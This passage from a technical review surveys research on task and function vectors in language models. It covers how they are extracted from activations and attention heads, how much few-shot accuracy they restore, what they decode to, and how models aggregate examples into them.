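$$\frac{\lVert S \rVert^2}{\lVert S \rVert^2 + \lVert E \rVert^2} = 0.473, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{\lVert E \rVert}{\lVert S \rVert} = \sqrt{\frac{0.527}{0.473}} \approx 1.06$$

The model-specific part is slightly larger than the shared one.

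The shared part is still enough to transfer much of a task. The method finds a linear change to the new model's image embeddings that reproduces another model's descriptor, and builds this change into the new model's last layer. It needs the class names and about 30 unlabelled images per class. Combining two tasks from two other models raised accuracy from 61.0% to 79.1% on one task and to 72.6% on the other. These gains were 80% and 74% of what the new model gained from descriptors of its own fine-tuning. Random descriptors of the same size reduced accuracy to about 32%. Transfer worked poorly for car models and scenes, where even the model's own descriptors added only about 2 points.

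The agreement between models doesn't by itself show that they solve a task in the same way. Some agreement in their outputs is expected, because fine-tuning on the same labels pushes every model to bring satellite photographs of forests closer to the word "forest", whatever happens inside it. A test on satellite images from a dataset that supplied neither images nor class names for the transfer is more informative. Descriptors from two related datasets, measured on one other model, raised average accuracy in this test from 70.4% to 76.1%, so the transferred change did more than adjust the scores of particular class names.

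This and the success of rotations in THESEUS and BiCo suggest that separately trained models share some of the features a task relies on, and that fine-tuning changes their use of those features in partly similar ways. The weights that implement the change are specific to each model.

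## How is a task vector extracted from activations, and how much of the task does it restore?

To test an activation task vector, researchers insert it into a prompt without examples and measure how often the model answers correctly. In the two original experiments, both from 2023, the vector restored much of the accuracy that examples would have given. Results were much less consistent in a 2025 test on 36 models.

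### Recording one hidden state

Hendel and colleagues proposed that a model handles a few-shot prompt in two stages. The first $L$ layers turn the examples $S$ into a vector that describes the task, and the remaining layers apply that vector to the query $x$. The stages are hard to separate in an ordinary run because the hidden state at the last arrow may already contain information about the query, and the later layers can still attend to the examples.

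Hendel and colleagues' procedure avoids both problems. They first record the last arrow's hidden state after layer $L$ on a prompt that ends with a dummy query, such as "Plum", so the vector can't contain the answer to the real query. They then patch this vector in at the same layer on a prompt with only the real query and an arrow, so the later layers can get information about the task only from the vector. They also tried blocking attention to the query instead of using a dummy, but this worked poorly.

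To choose $L$, they tried different layers on development data and kept the best. The three LLaMA models have 32, 40 and 60 layers, yet accuracy peaked at a similar intermediate layer in all of them.

They tested 18 tasks, which covered simple algorithms, translation, grammar and factual knowledge, on seven models: three sizes of LLaMA, three sizes of Pythia (a family of open research models) and GPT-J. The vector kept around 80–90% of few-shot accuracy, while the same models reached only 10–20% with neither examples nor a vector. These are some of the results for the LLaMA model with 13 billion weights:

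| Task | Query only (%) | Query with vector (%) | Few-shot prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present to past tense | 1 | 100 | 98 |
| Country to capital | 17 | 84 | 86 |
| Antonyms | 19 | 74 | 80 |
| English to French | 15 | 70 | 84 |
| French to English | 25 | 54 | 72 |
| Last letter in a list | 7 | 70 | 92 |
| First letter in a list | 77 | 100 | 100 |
| Previous letter of the alphabet | 5 | 34 | 50 |
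| Average of all 18 tasks | 15 | 79 | 87 |

The model usually picks the first letter of a list even without help, so success on that task is weak evidence that the vector works. The vector also clearly fails on some tasks, which the averages don't show. In the smallest Pythia model, translation from English into Spanish was 26% accurate with the vector and 76% with examples. But GPT-J named the next letter of the alphabet more reliably with the vector (100%) than with examples (86%).

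All the tasks had single-token answers. Hendel and colleagues note that harder tasks, such as arithmetic reasoning, may need more than one vector.

### Building a vector from attention heads

When Todd and colleagues first tried adding an average hidden state at layer 12 of GPT-J, the model produced the right antonym for 24.3% of prompts without examples.

A hidden state mixes everything the model has computed at that position, so they looked for the components that add information about the task. They searched only the attention heads, because this information has to get from the examples to the last token, and attention heads move information between positions.

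**Average each head's output.** For each task $t$, they collected a set $P_t$ of 100 prompts with ten examples each, keeping only prompts that the model answered correctly. They then averaged the output of every head $j$ in every layer $\ell$ at the last token:

$$\bar{a}_{\ell j}^{\,t} = \frac{1}{|P_t|} \sum_{p \in P_t} a_{\ell j}(p)$$

**Test each head on prompts with shuffled labels.** A shuffled antonym prompt might contain "hot → down, wet → cold, up → dry, big →". The words are the same as before, but the pairs no longer show a consistent relation. Todd and colleagues ran the model on such a prompt $\tilde{p}$, replaced one head's output with its average from the correct prompts, and measured how much the probability of the right answer $y$ changed. This is the head's causal indirect effect (CIE):

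$$\text{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde{p}) = f\big(\tilde{p} \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar{a}_{\ell j}^{\,t}\big)[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y]$$

Here $f(\tilde{p})[y]$ is the probability the model assigns to $y$. If replacing one head's output raises the probability of "small" from 0.10 to 0.15, the effect is 0.05.

**Average the effects and choose heads.** The average indirect effect (AIE) is the mean over the shuffled prompts $\tilde{P}_t$ for each task, and then over all tasks $\mathcal{T}$:

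$$\text{AIE}(a_{\ell j}) = \underset{t \in \mathcal{T}}{\text{mean}}\ \Big[\ \underset{\tilde{p} \in \tilde{P}_t}{\text{mean}}\ \text{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde{p})\ \Big]$$

For GPT-J, they used 18 tasks with 25 shuffled prompts each and kept the ten heads with the highest scores. Adding more heads helped little on most tasks. For larger models, they increased the number of heads roughly in proportion to the total number of heads in the model. They used 20 for the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 and 100 for the 70-billion-weight version.

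The function vector is the sum of the chosen heads' average outputs. Todd and colleagues used the same ten heads for every task, so the vectors for antonyms and capitals differ only in those heads' average outputs. To use a vector, they added it to the hidden state at the last token, about a third of the way through the model (layer 9 of 28 in GPT-J).

No single head has a large effect. The strongest head in GPT-J raises the probability of the right answer by about 0.053 on average, and the strongest in the largest Llama 2 model raises it by about 0.037. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) also reports that most heads score near zero and only a few have a measurable effect.

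### How much accuracy function vectors restore

Todd and colleagues tested the vectors on shuffled prompts and on zero-shot prompts. Their main results are averages over six tasks: antonyms, capitalisation, capital cities, English-to-French translation, past tenses and plurals.

| Model | Shuffled labels, no vector (%) | Shuffled labels, with vector (%) | Zero-shot, no vector (%) | Zero-shot, with vector (%) |
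|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion weights) | 39.1 | 90.8 | 5.5 | 57.5 |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 32.5 | 90.7 | 6.7 | 57.1 |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 52.3 | 96.5 | 8.2 | 83.8 |

These tests counted only queries that the model had already answered correctly with ten examples. The 57.5% for GPT-J is a share of those queries, so accuracy on all queries could be lower. In an appendix, Todd and colleagues repeated the zero-shot test on all queries and found similar results, with slight drops on a few tasks.

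The vectors worked much better on shuffled prompts than on zero-shot prompts. A shuffled prompt still shows the format and the kind of answer to give, such as a capital city or a French word, so the vector only has to supply the relation between the words. In a zero-shot prompt, the vector has to supply the format and the kind of answer too.

Adding the average hidden state to GPT-J gave 79.5% on shuffled prompts but only 9.5% on zero-shot prompts, so selecting heads made a large difference. The comparison may somewhat understate how well the average hidden state works, because it was made at layer 9, and the average state had done considerably better on antonyms at layer 12.

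Results also varied by task. In another zero-shot test, GPT-J scored 83.2% on capitals, 48.2% on antonyms and 19.7% on past tenses. On 34 further tasks, GPT-J averaged 46.1% and the largest Llama 2 averaged 74.2%. For a few tasks, including synonyms and sentiment, the vectors had little effect on GPT-J.

The two papers' results don't establish that a whole hidden state works better than a function vector, because their tests differed. Hendel and colleagues chose the best layer for each model, replaced the hidden state instead of adding to it, and used different word lists and prompts. In their test, GPT-J produced 43% of antonyms with no vector, compared with an average of 5.5% in Todd and colleagues' zero-shot test.

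#### Ordinary text

Todd and colleagues tested whether a vector extracted from lists of word pairs still works when the pairs are formatted differently. Across 20 other formats, GPT-J's zero-shot accuracy averaged 40.0% with the vector and 6.2% without it, though it varied widely between formats.

They also inserted query words into ordinary sentences and added the vector at the last token of the prompt and at each token the model generated. They counted an answer as correct if the right word appeared within the first five generated tokens. In the sentence 'The word "x", means', the antonym vector raised the share of correct antonyms from 1.5% to 55.2%. For example, GPT-J completed the sentence for "limitless" with "finite". The vector was nearly as effective (52.7%) when the sentence was worded to elicit a synonym, so it can override the wording of the prompt.

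A vector can also change more than the researchers intended. After translating "link" into French, GPT-J sometimes continued the sentence in French. The examples had shown only single-word translations, so the vector seems to contain something like "write in French" as well as "translate this word".

### What the vectors contain

Hendel and colleagues made 50 vectors for each task, using different examples and dummy queries. Vectors for the same task lay closer together than vectors for different tasks, and a two-dimensional map showed a separate cluster for each task. This means the choice of examples matters little, but the clusters could reflect subject matter rather than the task itself, since prompts about capitals, for example, always contain countries and cities.

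#### Projecting a vector onto the vocabulary

A more direct approach, called the logit lens, is to treat the vector as if it were the model's final hidden state and see which tokens the model would predict. When Hendel and colleagues applied it to the 13-billion-weight LLaMA, the top 20 tokens for the French-to-English translation task included "English" and "translate", and those for the task of giving the previous letter included "alphabet" and "preceding". None of these words appeared in the prompts.

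However, the same lists contained unrelated tokens such as "Mason" and "Stuart", and other models gave less informative lists. GPT-J's vector for capitals decoded to cities such as London and Paris, which are possible answers rather than a description of the task. Its translation vector decoded to words like "other", "name" and "the", which don't identify the task at all.

Function vectors gave similarly mixed results when decoded. The past-tense vector decoded to past-tense verbs and the capitals vector to capital cities, while the antonym vector decoded to words such as "negate" and "counterpart". The English-to-French vector decoded to nonsense.

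#### Rebuilding a vector from its words

If a function vector worked simply by making certain words more likely, any other vector that favoured the same words should work too. Todd and colleagues tested this by training new vectors to match the decoded probabilities of the original, either for its top 100 tokens or for all 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary. These are the zero-shot accuracies for GPT-J:

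| Task | Original vector (%) | Matched on top 100 tokens (%) | Matched on all tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 48.2 | 4.8 | 39.6 |
| Capitalisation | 70.5 | 5.7 | 51.5 |
| Country to capital | 83.2 | 58.1 | 29.0 |
| English to French | 44.7 | 4.8 | 42.0 |
| Present to past tense | 19.7 | 4.4 | 6.8 |
| Singular to plural | 47.0 | 23.3 | 27.4 |

For four of the six tasks, matching the top 100 tokens gave 6% or less, although the new vectors reproduced those tokens' probabilities almost exactly. Making the right words more likely is therefore not enough to restore a task. Capitals were the exception, perhaps because a model that is given a country and made more likely to output city names is already likely to output the capital.

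Matching the probabilities of all tokens is a weaker test because GPT-J's hidden state has only 4,096 entries, so 50,000 exact probabilities would almost completely determine the vector's direction. The new vectors probably fell short because the match was slightly imperfect, and small errors in the probabilities can correspond to larger differences between the vectors.

Todd and colleagues add a logical argument against the idea that the vector just shifts one word's representation to another's. Suppose that adding a fixed vector $v$ to the representation of "big" gave that of "small", and the other way round:

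$$w_{\text{big}} + v = w_{\text{small}}, \qquad w_{\text{small}} + v = w_{\text{big}}$$

One antonym vector works in both directions, even though adding the two equations gives $2v = 0$, which would mean $v$ has no effect. A vector for "next item" likewise led GPT-J to output January for December and "a" for "z".

Function vectors worked best when added in the early and middle layers and had almost no effect in the last third or so of the model. This also suggests that later layers have to use the vector to compute the answer. If the vector raised the probability of the answer directly, adding it near the end should work just as well.

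*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) extends the comparison to Llama, Gemma and Mistral models. It finds function vectors that induce a task with over 90% accuracy but decode to incoherent lists of tokens, and concludes that the vectors encode instructions for a computation rather than answers. On tasks with such vectors, injecting them raised a logit-lens score by up to 0.91 in Mistral but hardly at all in Llama and Gemma.

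#### Vectors for the wrong task

High accuracy and stability don't guarantee that a vector encodes the intended task. The forum post *The imposters among us function vectors that ace every check* describes vectors extracted from a small Llama 3.2 model for the task of moving forward by a set number of months. When the example prompts contained few distinct months, the vectors still passed the usual checks. Vectors from separate halves of the prompts had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, and injecting them tripled zero-shot accuracy.

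But these vectors made the model name a month next to the one in the query, whatever the set number was. A gain over the zero-shot baseline can therefore come from the model doing a related but simpler task. To detect this, researchers have to look at the wrong answers as well as count the right ones.

### Combining function vectors

Earlier, the analogy between Amazon and Yelp reviews estimated a weight task vector from three others. Todd and colleagues tried the same arithmetic with function vectors. Take the list "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". One task is to copy the first item (Italy), another is to copy the last (France), and a third is to give the capital of the first (Rome). The vector for giving the capital of the last item (Paris) should then be

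$$v_{\text{last-capital}} = v_{\text{first-capital}} + v_{\text{last-copy}} - v_{\text{first-copy}}$$

The difference between the two copying vectors should represent "last instead of first", and adding it to the first-capital vector should change which country the model uses.

Todd and colleagues compared the composed vector with one extracted directly from examples of the combined task, and with ordinary ten-example prompts. This time they counted all queries. The table gives five of the eight tasks they tried:

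| Task, applied to the last item | GPT-J: examples / extracted / composed (%) | Llama 2 70B: examples / extracted / composed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 32 / 15 / 60 | 81 / 91 / 94 |
| Capitalisation | 91 / 64 / 76 | 99 / 93 / 95 |
| Present to past tense | 89 / 18 / 29 | 98 / 93 / 94 |
| Antonyms | 25 / 2 / 7 | 67 / 43 / 47 |
| English to French | 45 / 16 / 6 | 84 / 13 / 17 |

In GPT-J, the composed vector beat the extracted one on seven of the eight tasks. For capitals, it also did much better than the ten-example prompt. GPT-J may be poor at inferring a two-part task from examples, while each of the three simpler tasks gives a clear vector. In the largest Llama 2, composed and extracted vectors performed about equally well.

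However, the model with 13 billion weights reached only 37% on capitals with the composed vector, compared with 73% with the extracted one, so composition doesn't always improve with size. English-to-French translation failed in all three models. All eight tests made the same change, from the first item of a list to the last. Todd and colleagues suggest that composition works here because selecting a word and transforming it are separate steps in the model. If so, composition may not work for two transformations of the same word.

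### Results across model families

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested both methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion weights. It compared the accuracy each model reached with the vector to the accuracy it reached from five examples. For function vectors, it tried the original settings and then searched over the layer, the number of heads (from 2 to 1,024) and a multiplier on the vector (from 0.5 to 64). The multiplier can matter because the sum of a few heads' outputs may be too small to affect a much larger hidden state. For residual-stream task vectors, it searched only over the layer.

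These are the shares of all combinations of model and task in which the vector recovered at least a given part of five-example accuracy:

| Part of five-example accuracy | Function vector, default settings (%) | Function vector, after search (%) | Residual-stream task vector (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 47 | 76 | 69 |
| Three quarters | 37 | 68 | 54 |
| Nine tenths | 20 | 52 | 35 |
| All | 12 | 28 | 16 |

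Even with the search, about a quarter of the combinations stayed below half of five-example accuracy. These figures are optimistic because Da Silva and colleagues took the best result for each combination. The search covers about 2,000 settings for a 32-layer model, and with only 50 test words, the best result will partly reflect luck.

Comparing averages with individual cases explains only part of the difference from the founding results. In the LLaMA model with 13 billion weights, the vectors of Hendel and colleagues recovered more than half of few-shot accuracy on all 18 tasks and at least nine tenths on ten of them. The choice of tasks also explains some of the gap. Eight of the 11 tasks in the newer test were translations. Half of these were from English into another language, and function vectors were weak at those in many models. The share of successes would probably be higher with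 a more varied set of tasks.

Da Silva and colleagues looked for an explanation in architectural features such as the number of layers and the type of attention, but found no clear pattern. Further training after pre-training, such as instruction tuning, tended to help function vectors and harm residual-stream task vectors. *Steerable but Not Decodable* also found that instruction tuning helped function vectors, by 21 percentage points on average in Llama, 9 in Gemma and 7 in Mistral. Residual-stream task vectors worked reasonably well in all seven models with at least 13 billion weights.

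#### How many heads are needed?

Da Silva and colleagues also question the idea that a few heads transport the task. In a Mistral model with 1,024 heads, the vector for capitals had no effect until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512. Translation from English generally needed at least 64 heads, while the other tasks worked best with fewer.

This can be consistent with the finding that only a few heads have a measurable causal effect, because the scoring method changes one head at a time. If many heads carry similar information, changing any one of them may have almost no effect, even if each contributes to the sum. A list of high-scoring heads can therefore leave out some that help transport the task.

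*Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (2025) applied the basic method to models that process images and text, choosing ten heads separately for each visual relation. The vectors clearly improved zero-shot accuracy and, as in language models, worked best in intermediate layers. Using more than four examples per prompt made little difference.

### Other ways to choose the heads

Testing heads one at a time takes a lot of computation. Testing all 448 heads in GPT-J on 18 tasks, with 25 prompts per task, requires 201,600 runs, each with one head's output replaced. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) used 37 tasks with 100 prompts each, which would take more than eight times as many runs on the same model.

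In *Fast & Faithful Function Vectors*, Pham, Segeler and colleagues (2026) replaced these runs with layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts from the model's score for an answer and works backwards, dividing the score among the components that contributed to it. One forward and one backward pass can therefore score every head at once. For instruction vectors, they found that heads chosen this way gave substantially better accuracy and took less computation to identify.

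They also found that distributing the intervention worked better than adding a single sum. Todd and colleagues had described one way to distribute it, by adding each head's average output at that head's own layer. A single sum adds outputs from several layers at one layer, which relies on nearby layers using similar coordinates.

Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, choose heads by how unusual their output is. They first run the model on a large body of text and record how much attention each head typically pays from one kind of token to another, and what it typically copies. From these averages, they predict the head's output at a token of type $s$ in a given prompt:

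$$\hat{z} = \sum_t \hat{A}_{st}\, \mu_t$$

Here $t$ runs over the types of token in the prompt, $\hat{A}_{st}$ is the head's expected attention to type $t$, and $\mu_t$ is the average vector it copies from that type. The difference $z - \hat{z}$ between the actual and predicted output is the part that depends on this particular prompt. The prediction doesn't depend on the order of the tokens, so it is the same for an antonym prompt with the right pairs and one with the same words shuffled.

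Adler and colleagues select the heads that deviate most from their averages on prompts for a task and inject the differences as a function vector. They report accuracy comparable to causal selection. Once the averages are available, scoring the heads takes only one forward pass.

Other experiments by Adler and colleagues support the idea that these deviations matter for in-context learning. When they replaced every head's output in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, with the predicted output, the loss (the model's error in predicting the next token) rose by 18.0 on few-shot prompts but only 2.4 on ordinary text. But large deviations are not specific to tasks. When they ranked the heads of GPT-2 by their deviation on ordinary text, five of the top 20 carried information about a token's position.

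## How does a model build the vector from the examples in a prompt?

A language model seems to build the vector in two steps. It first forms a representation of each example at its answer tokens, using information from earlier examples. Attention heads, mostly in the middle layers, then combine these representations at the prompt's last token, roughly as a weighted sum. Most of the detailed evidence comes from Google's Gemma models and from tasks with very short answers.

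### From the examples to the last token

In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) tested which positions in a prompt pass information to which others by cutting connections between them in Gemma-2 2B. They used five tasks that the model does well: copying, capitalisation, capital cities, past tenses and naming a famous person's sport. To cut the connection from position A to position B, they replaced the keys and values that B reads at A with those from a prompt of random words. They did this in every layer and head at once, while other positions still read A's real keys and values.

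The simplest hypothesis is that the model works out the task from each example separately and then pools the results. This needs only three kinds of connection: from each example's input to its own output, from each output to the last token, and from the query word to the last token. When every other connection between positions was cut, the model kept at least 85% of its full accuracy on three tasks, but less than 60% on the capitalisation and capitals tasks. Restoring some connections between examples, usually from each example to the next, raised accuracy to at least 90% of the full model's on ten-example prompts. The same connections were enough in the versions with 9 and 27 billion weights.

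Bakalova and colleagues call the flow of information between examples contextualization and the flow into the last token aggregation. Contextualization happens in the lower half of the model, and most aggregation happens in the middle and upper layers. The function vector heads they located with the method of Todd and colleagues mostly carried out aggregation, copying information from the examples' outputs to the last token.

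They then tested what each connection carries by replacing its content with content from other prompts:

- **From outputs to the last token.** Content from other valid examples of the same task worked just as well, so this connection carries the task and not the particular words. Mismatched pairs such as "France, London" made the model fail on four of the five tasks. On the sport task, they preserved over 90% of accuracy.
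- **Between outputs.** These connections carry the type of output, such as cities, and sometimes the task itself.
- **Between inputs.** These carry the type of input, such as countries. Replacing one country with another did no harm.

The sport result suggests that the examples sometimes only have to pair people with sports, which may be why in-context learning can still work when the labels are wrong.

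The last token does not seem to give more weight to examples that resemble the query word, although many theories of in-context learning based on linear regression assume that it does. When Bakalova and colleagues replaced the keys or queries used for aggregation with those from other prompts for the same task, accuracy hardly changed.

### One vector for each example

In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the aggregation step in six Gemma-2 and Llama 3 models. They computed a function vector for each prompt separately, whereas Todd and colleagues averaged the heads' outputs over many prompts. To isolate the contribution of example $i$, Wang and colleagues masked attention so that the last token could attend only to that example and the query word. They then summed the outputs of the function vector heads to get the per-example vector $v_i$.

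They test whether the vector for the full prompt is approximately a weighted sum of these:

$$v_{\text{FV}} \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i v_i$$

The weights are fitted by least squares, which minimises the total squared difference between the two sides. A whole batch of prompts shares the same weights, so $w_2$ is the weight on the second example in every prompt. This makes the test fairly strict. Function vectors in Gemma-2 2B have 2,304 entries, so with 100 prompts of five examples each, only five weights would have to fit 230,400 numbers.

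In Gemma-2 2B, the fitted sums had a mean cosine similarity of at least 0.925 with the real vectors. The mean $R^2$, the share of variation the fit accounts for, was at least 0.875. Both results held whether or not the examples could exchange information.

Wang and colleagues also injected the fitted sums into prompts with only a query, which recovered most of the real function vectors' accuracy. In a smaller check with 20 examples per prompt, the cosine fell as low as 0.846 and $R^2$ as low as 0.694, but injecting the sums still gave between 82% and 112% of the real vectors' accuracy.

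#### How much of this follows from attention itself?

An attention head's output is always a weighted sum, so some additivity is guaranteed. Let $A_i$ be the head's total attention to example $i$ and $u_i$ the average vector it copies from there. Let $A_q$ and $u_q$ be the same quantities for the query word. Leaving out any other tokens, the head's output is

$$a = A_q u_q + \sum_i A_i u_i$$

When the mask hides all the other examples, the head has to divide its full attention between example $i$ and the query word:

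$$a^{(i)} = \frac{A_i u_i + A_q u_q}{A_i + A_q}$$

If the mask changed nothing else, it would follow that

$$a = \sum_i (A_i + A_q)\, a^{(i)} - (n-1)\, A_q u_q$$

For a single head and a single prompt, the output would therefore be an exact weighted sum of the per-example outputs, apart from a correction for the query word.

Wang and colleagues' fit goes beyond this in three ways. First, attention weights vary between prompts, but the fit uses one set for all of them. Second, attention weights also vary between heads, but the fit gives each example one weight for all heads. Third, hiding examples changes what the last token has already computed in earlier layers, which can change where the heads attend. Wang and colleagues make the first and third points in reply to the objection that their result is trivial.

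They also ran two null tests. In one, they shuffled the entries of every per-example vector in the same way, which preserves the vectors' lengths and the angles between them. The cosine of the fit fell to near zero, so a few arbitrary vectors can't approximate a function vector.

The other test paired each function vector with per-example vectors from a different prompt for the same task, and still gave cosines of about 0.80–0.85 and an $R^2$ of about 0.70–0.80. Much of the close fit therefore comes from a direction that all prompts for a task share. Using the right examples removes very roughly half of the variation that the wrong ones leave unexplained, and only this improvement is evidence that the vectors for a prompt's particular examples add up to its function vector. The injection test can't separate the effect of the particular examples from that of the shared direction either, because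 the shared direction may be enough to induce the task. Comparing the fitted sum with a plain average of the per-example vectors, or with just one of them, would show how much the fitted weights matter.

### Ambiguous examples

The verb "put" is the same in the present and the past, so the example "put → put" fits both a past-tense task and a copying task. Bakalova and colleagues built past-tense prompts in which seven of the ten examples were ambiguous in this way. The full model still scored 95%. The version that processes each example separately scored 93% on ordinary past-tense prompts but 56% on these, and most of its errors were copies of the query word. Adding connections between neighbouring examples raised its accuracy only to 68%, while adding a larger set that also ran through the separators raised it to 89.9%.

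Passing information between examples could help here in two ways. The ambiguous examples could take on the past-tense meaning, or the clear examples could become strong enough to override the ambiguous ones. To find out which happens, Bakalova and colleagues took the information that the last token reads from one group of examples and replaced it with information from other prompts. Replacing it for the ambiguous group had little effect. Replacing it for the clear group greatly reduced accuracy, even when the new information came from prompts with only clear examples. The improvement therefore comes from the clear examples, but only after they have taken in information about the ambiguous ones.

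Wang and colleagues offer an explanation based on attention. With five-example past-tense prompts in Gemma-2 2B, where only the second and fourth examples were clear, the fitted weights were:

| | Example 1 | Example 2 (clear) | Example 3 | Example 4 (clear) | Example 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contact between examples | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Ordinary run | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.50 | −0.01 |

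Without contact, the last example has the largest weight, as in most of the ordinary tasks, but the two clear examples dominate when there is contact. The published weights may be unreliable, because the same five numbers appear for two different tasks under different conditions.

The heads' attention shows a similar shift. In past-tense prompts with three clear examples out of ten, contact raised the clear examples' share of the attention on examples from 32%, which is close to an even share, to 61%. On ordinary tasks, where all the examples are about equally useful, contact instead spread attention more evenly and reduced the advantage of later examples, most clearly in ten-example prompts.

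The extra attention to clear examples depends on their keys. When Wang and colleagues gave ambiguous examples the keys of clear ones, the difference disappeared and attention again depended mainly on position.

#### Where the heads attend and what they copy

Contact between examples could improve a function vector by changing where the heads attend, which depends on queries and keys (QK), or what they copy, which depends on values (V). Wang and colleagues separate the two by patching. They run each prompt with and without contact between examples, then combine the queries and keys from one run with the values from either run. Let $F(\text{QK}, \text{V})$ be the accuracy after injecting the resulting vector, where 1 means with contact and 0 means without. The contribution of attention is its average effect under the two settings of the values, and the contribution of the values is defined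 in the same way:

$$\phi_{\text{QK}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[F(1,0) - F(0,0)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[F(1,1) - F(0,1)\big]$$

$$\phi_{\text{V}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[F(0,1) - F(0,0)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[F(1,1) - F(1,0)\big]$$

Suppose accuracy is 40% with neither change, 60% with new attention only, 45% with new values only and 70% with both. Attention then contributes $(20 + 25)/2 = 22.5$ points and the values contribute $(5 + 10)/2 = 7.5$. These add up to the full gain of 30 points.

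Wang and colleagues counted how often each contribution reached 5 points, over all combinations of model, task, number of examples and, for ambiguous tasks, arrangement of examples:

| What contributed at least 5 points | Ambiguous tasks | Ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 93 | 25 |
| Both | 53 | 12 |
| Values only | 3 | 5 |
| Neither | 31 | 48 |
| Total | 180 | 90 |

Interaction between examples helps on ambiguous tasks mainly by directing attention, but it didn't have this effect in about half of the cases on ordinary tasks. Changing the values sometimes made the vector worse, and Wang and colleagues don't determine when this happens.

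Attention also depends on the query vector at the last token. On most ambiguous tasks, computing this vector from a prompt with unrelated examples shifted attention towards the ambiguous examples and clearly reduced accuracy. Changing the query word did less damage, except on capitalisation, where the query word mattered more. The examples don't need to show the exact task. In an exploratory test, query vectors from prompts that repeated each word often worked about as well as the original ones.

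### Prompts that mix several tasks

If the vector is roughly a sum over examples, a prompt with examples of two different tasks should produce a mixture of two task vectors. In *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024) tested prompts that mixed tasks on GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Qwen-1.5 72B. One prompt contained 20 examples each of naming a country's capital, naming its continent and capitalising its name, in random order.

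In all four sets of tasks they tried, every model typically gave noticeable probability to the correct answers for at least two tasks. Xiong and colleagues describe this as performing several tasks at once. But the model still produces only one answer when someone samples from it, so what it does at once is keep several answers likely. They suggest thinking of the output as a weighted mixture:

$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) \approx \sum_{\text{task}} P(\text{output} \mid \text{task}, \text{prompt})\; P(\text{task} \mid \text{prompt})$$

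The models often did not weight tasks by their share of the examples, which would have given each of three equally common tasks a third of the probability. GPT-3.5 strongly favored naming the capital, and all three models almost never gave the last letter of a word when other examples in the prompt gave the first.

The mixing doesn't require training on mixed prompts. Xiong and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model to pick out one character from a string of eight, with only one task in each training prompt. When half of the examples in a test prompt asked for the second character and half for the sixth, the model gave each answer a probability of about 50%.

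They also report that weighted averages of task vectors can reproduce the effect in language models. This fits the additive account, but the later layers are non-linear, so equal parts of two vectors need not give two equally likely answers. Wang and colleagues similarly note that tasks may compete in the layers that use the vector, although they find no sign that one task completely dominates while the vector is forming.

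### Features that detect a task and features that execute it

The studies above show where information about a task travels but not how a hidden state represents it. In *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to look for the components of this information in Gemma-1 2B. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Researchers call these vectors features and interpret each one by looking at the texts that activate it most.

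Their task vectors are average hidden states at the arrow tokens of few-shot prompts. Passing these vectors directly through the autoencoder gave more than ten features on average, most of them irrelevant to the task. This was partly because the autoencoder had learned from individual hidden states and not from averages. They therefore started from this decomposition and adjusted the feature weights $\theta$ to minimise

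$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}(\theta) + \lambda \lVert\theta\rVert_1$$

The first term is the model's error on zero-shot prompts after the rebuilt vector is injected. The second penalises the total size of the weights, which pushes unneeded ones to zero. $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty. The procedure removed about 70% of the active features without weakening the vector. However, it selects features that work when injected, and the model does not necessarily rely on the same ones in an ordinary run.

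The remaining features included what Kharlapenko and colleagues call task-execution features. These are active just before the model has to carry out a task, including in ordinary text. In the phrase "hot and cold", for example, an antonym feature is active on "and". In few-shot prompts, 89.8% of these features' activation fell on the arrows, which is partly expected because the vectors came from the arrows. Injecting a single execution feature mostly helped only its own task, though translation tasks shared some features.

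A search for other features that affect the answers found task-detection features, which are active once an example has completed a task. Output tokens accounted for 96.8% of their activation, and these are the same positions from which the last token gathers information in the circuits of Bakalova and colleagues. Detection features worked best when injected at layer 11, one layer before the execution features.

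To test whether detection features activate execution features, Kharlapenko and colleagues removed the detection features while keeping the attention patterns fixed. The matching execution features became much less active for most tasks. The link was unusually weak for the tasks of naming a person's profession and turning a verb into its "-ing" form.

The features explain only part of the computation. The search covered layers 10 to 17 of the model's 18. It also treated all the examples in a prompt as one, so it couldn't detect information passing between them. Removing all the features lowered performance, and keeping 500 of them prevented about 60% of that loss on average, counting the same feature on two types of token as two features.

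### Compression and expansion

Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *From Compression to Expansion*, followed the last token's hidden state through all the layers. They measured how closely the states for one task cluster together, compared with the distance between tasks. For tasks $A$ and $B$, with mean hidden states $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$, the ratio is

$$\frac{\text{var}_A + \text{var}_B}{2\,\lVert \mu_A - \mu_B \rVert^2}$$

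where $\text{var}_A$ is the average squared distance of task $A$'s states from $\mu_A$. A low value means that the states depend mostly on the task and little on the choice of examples.

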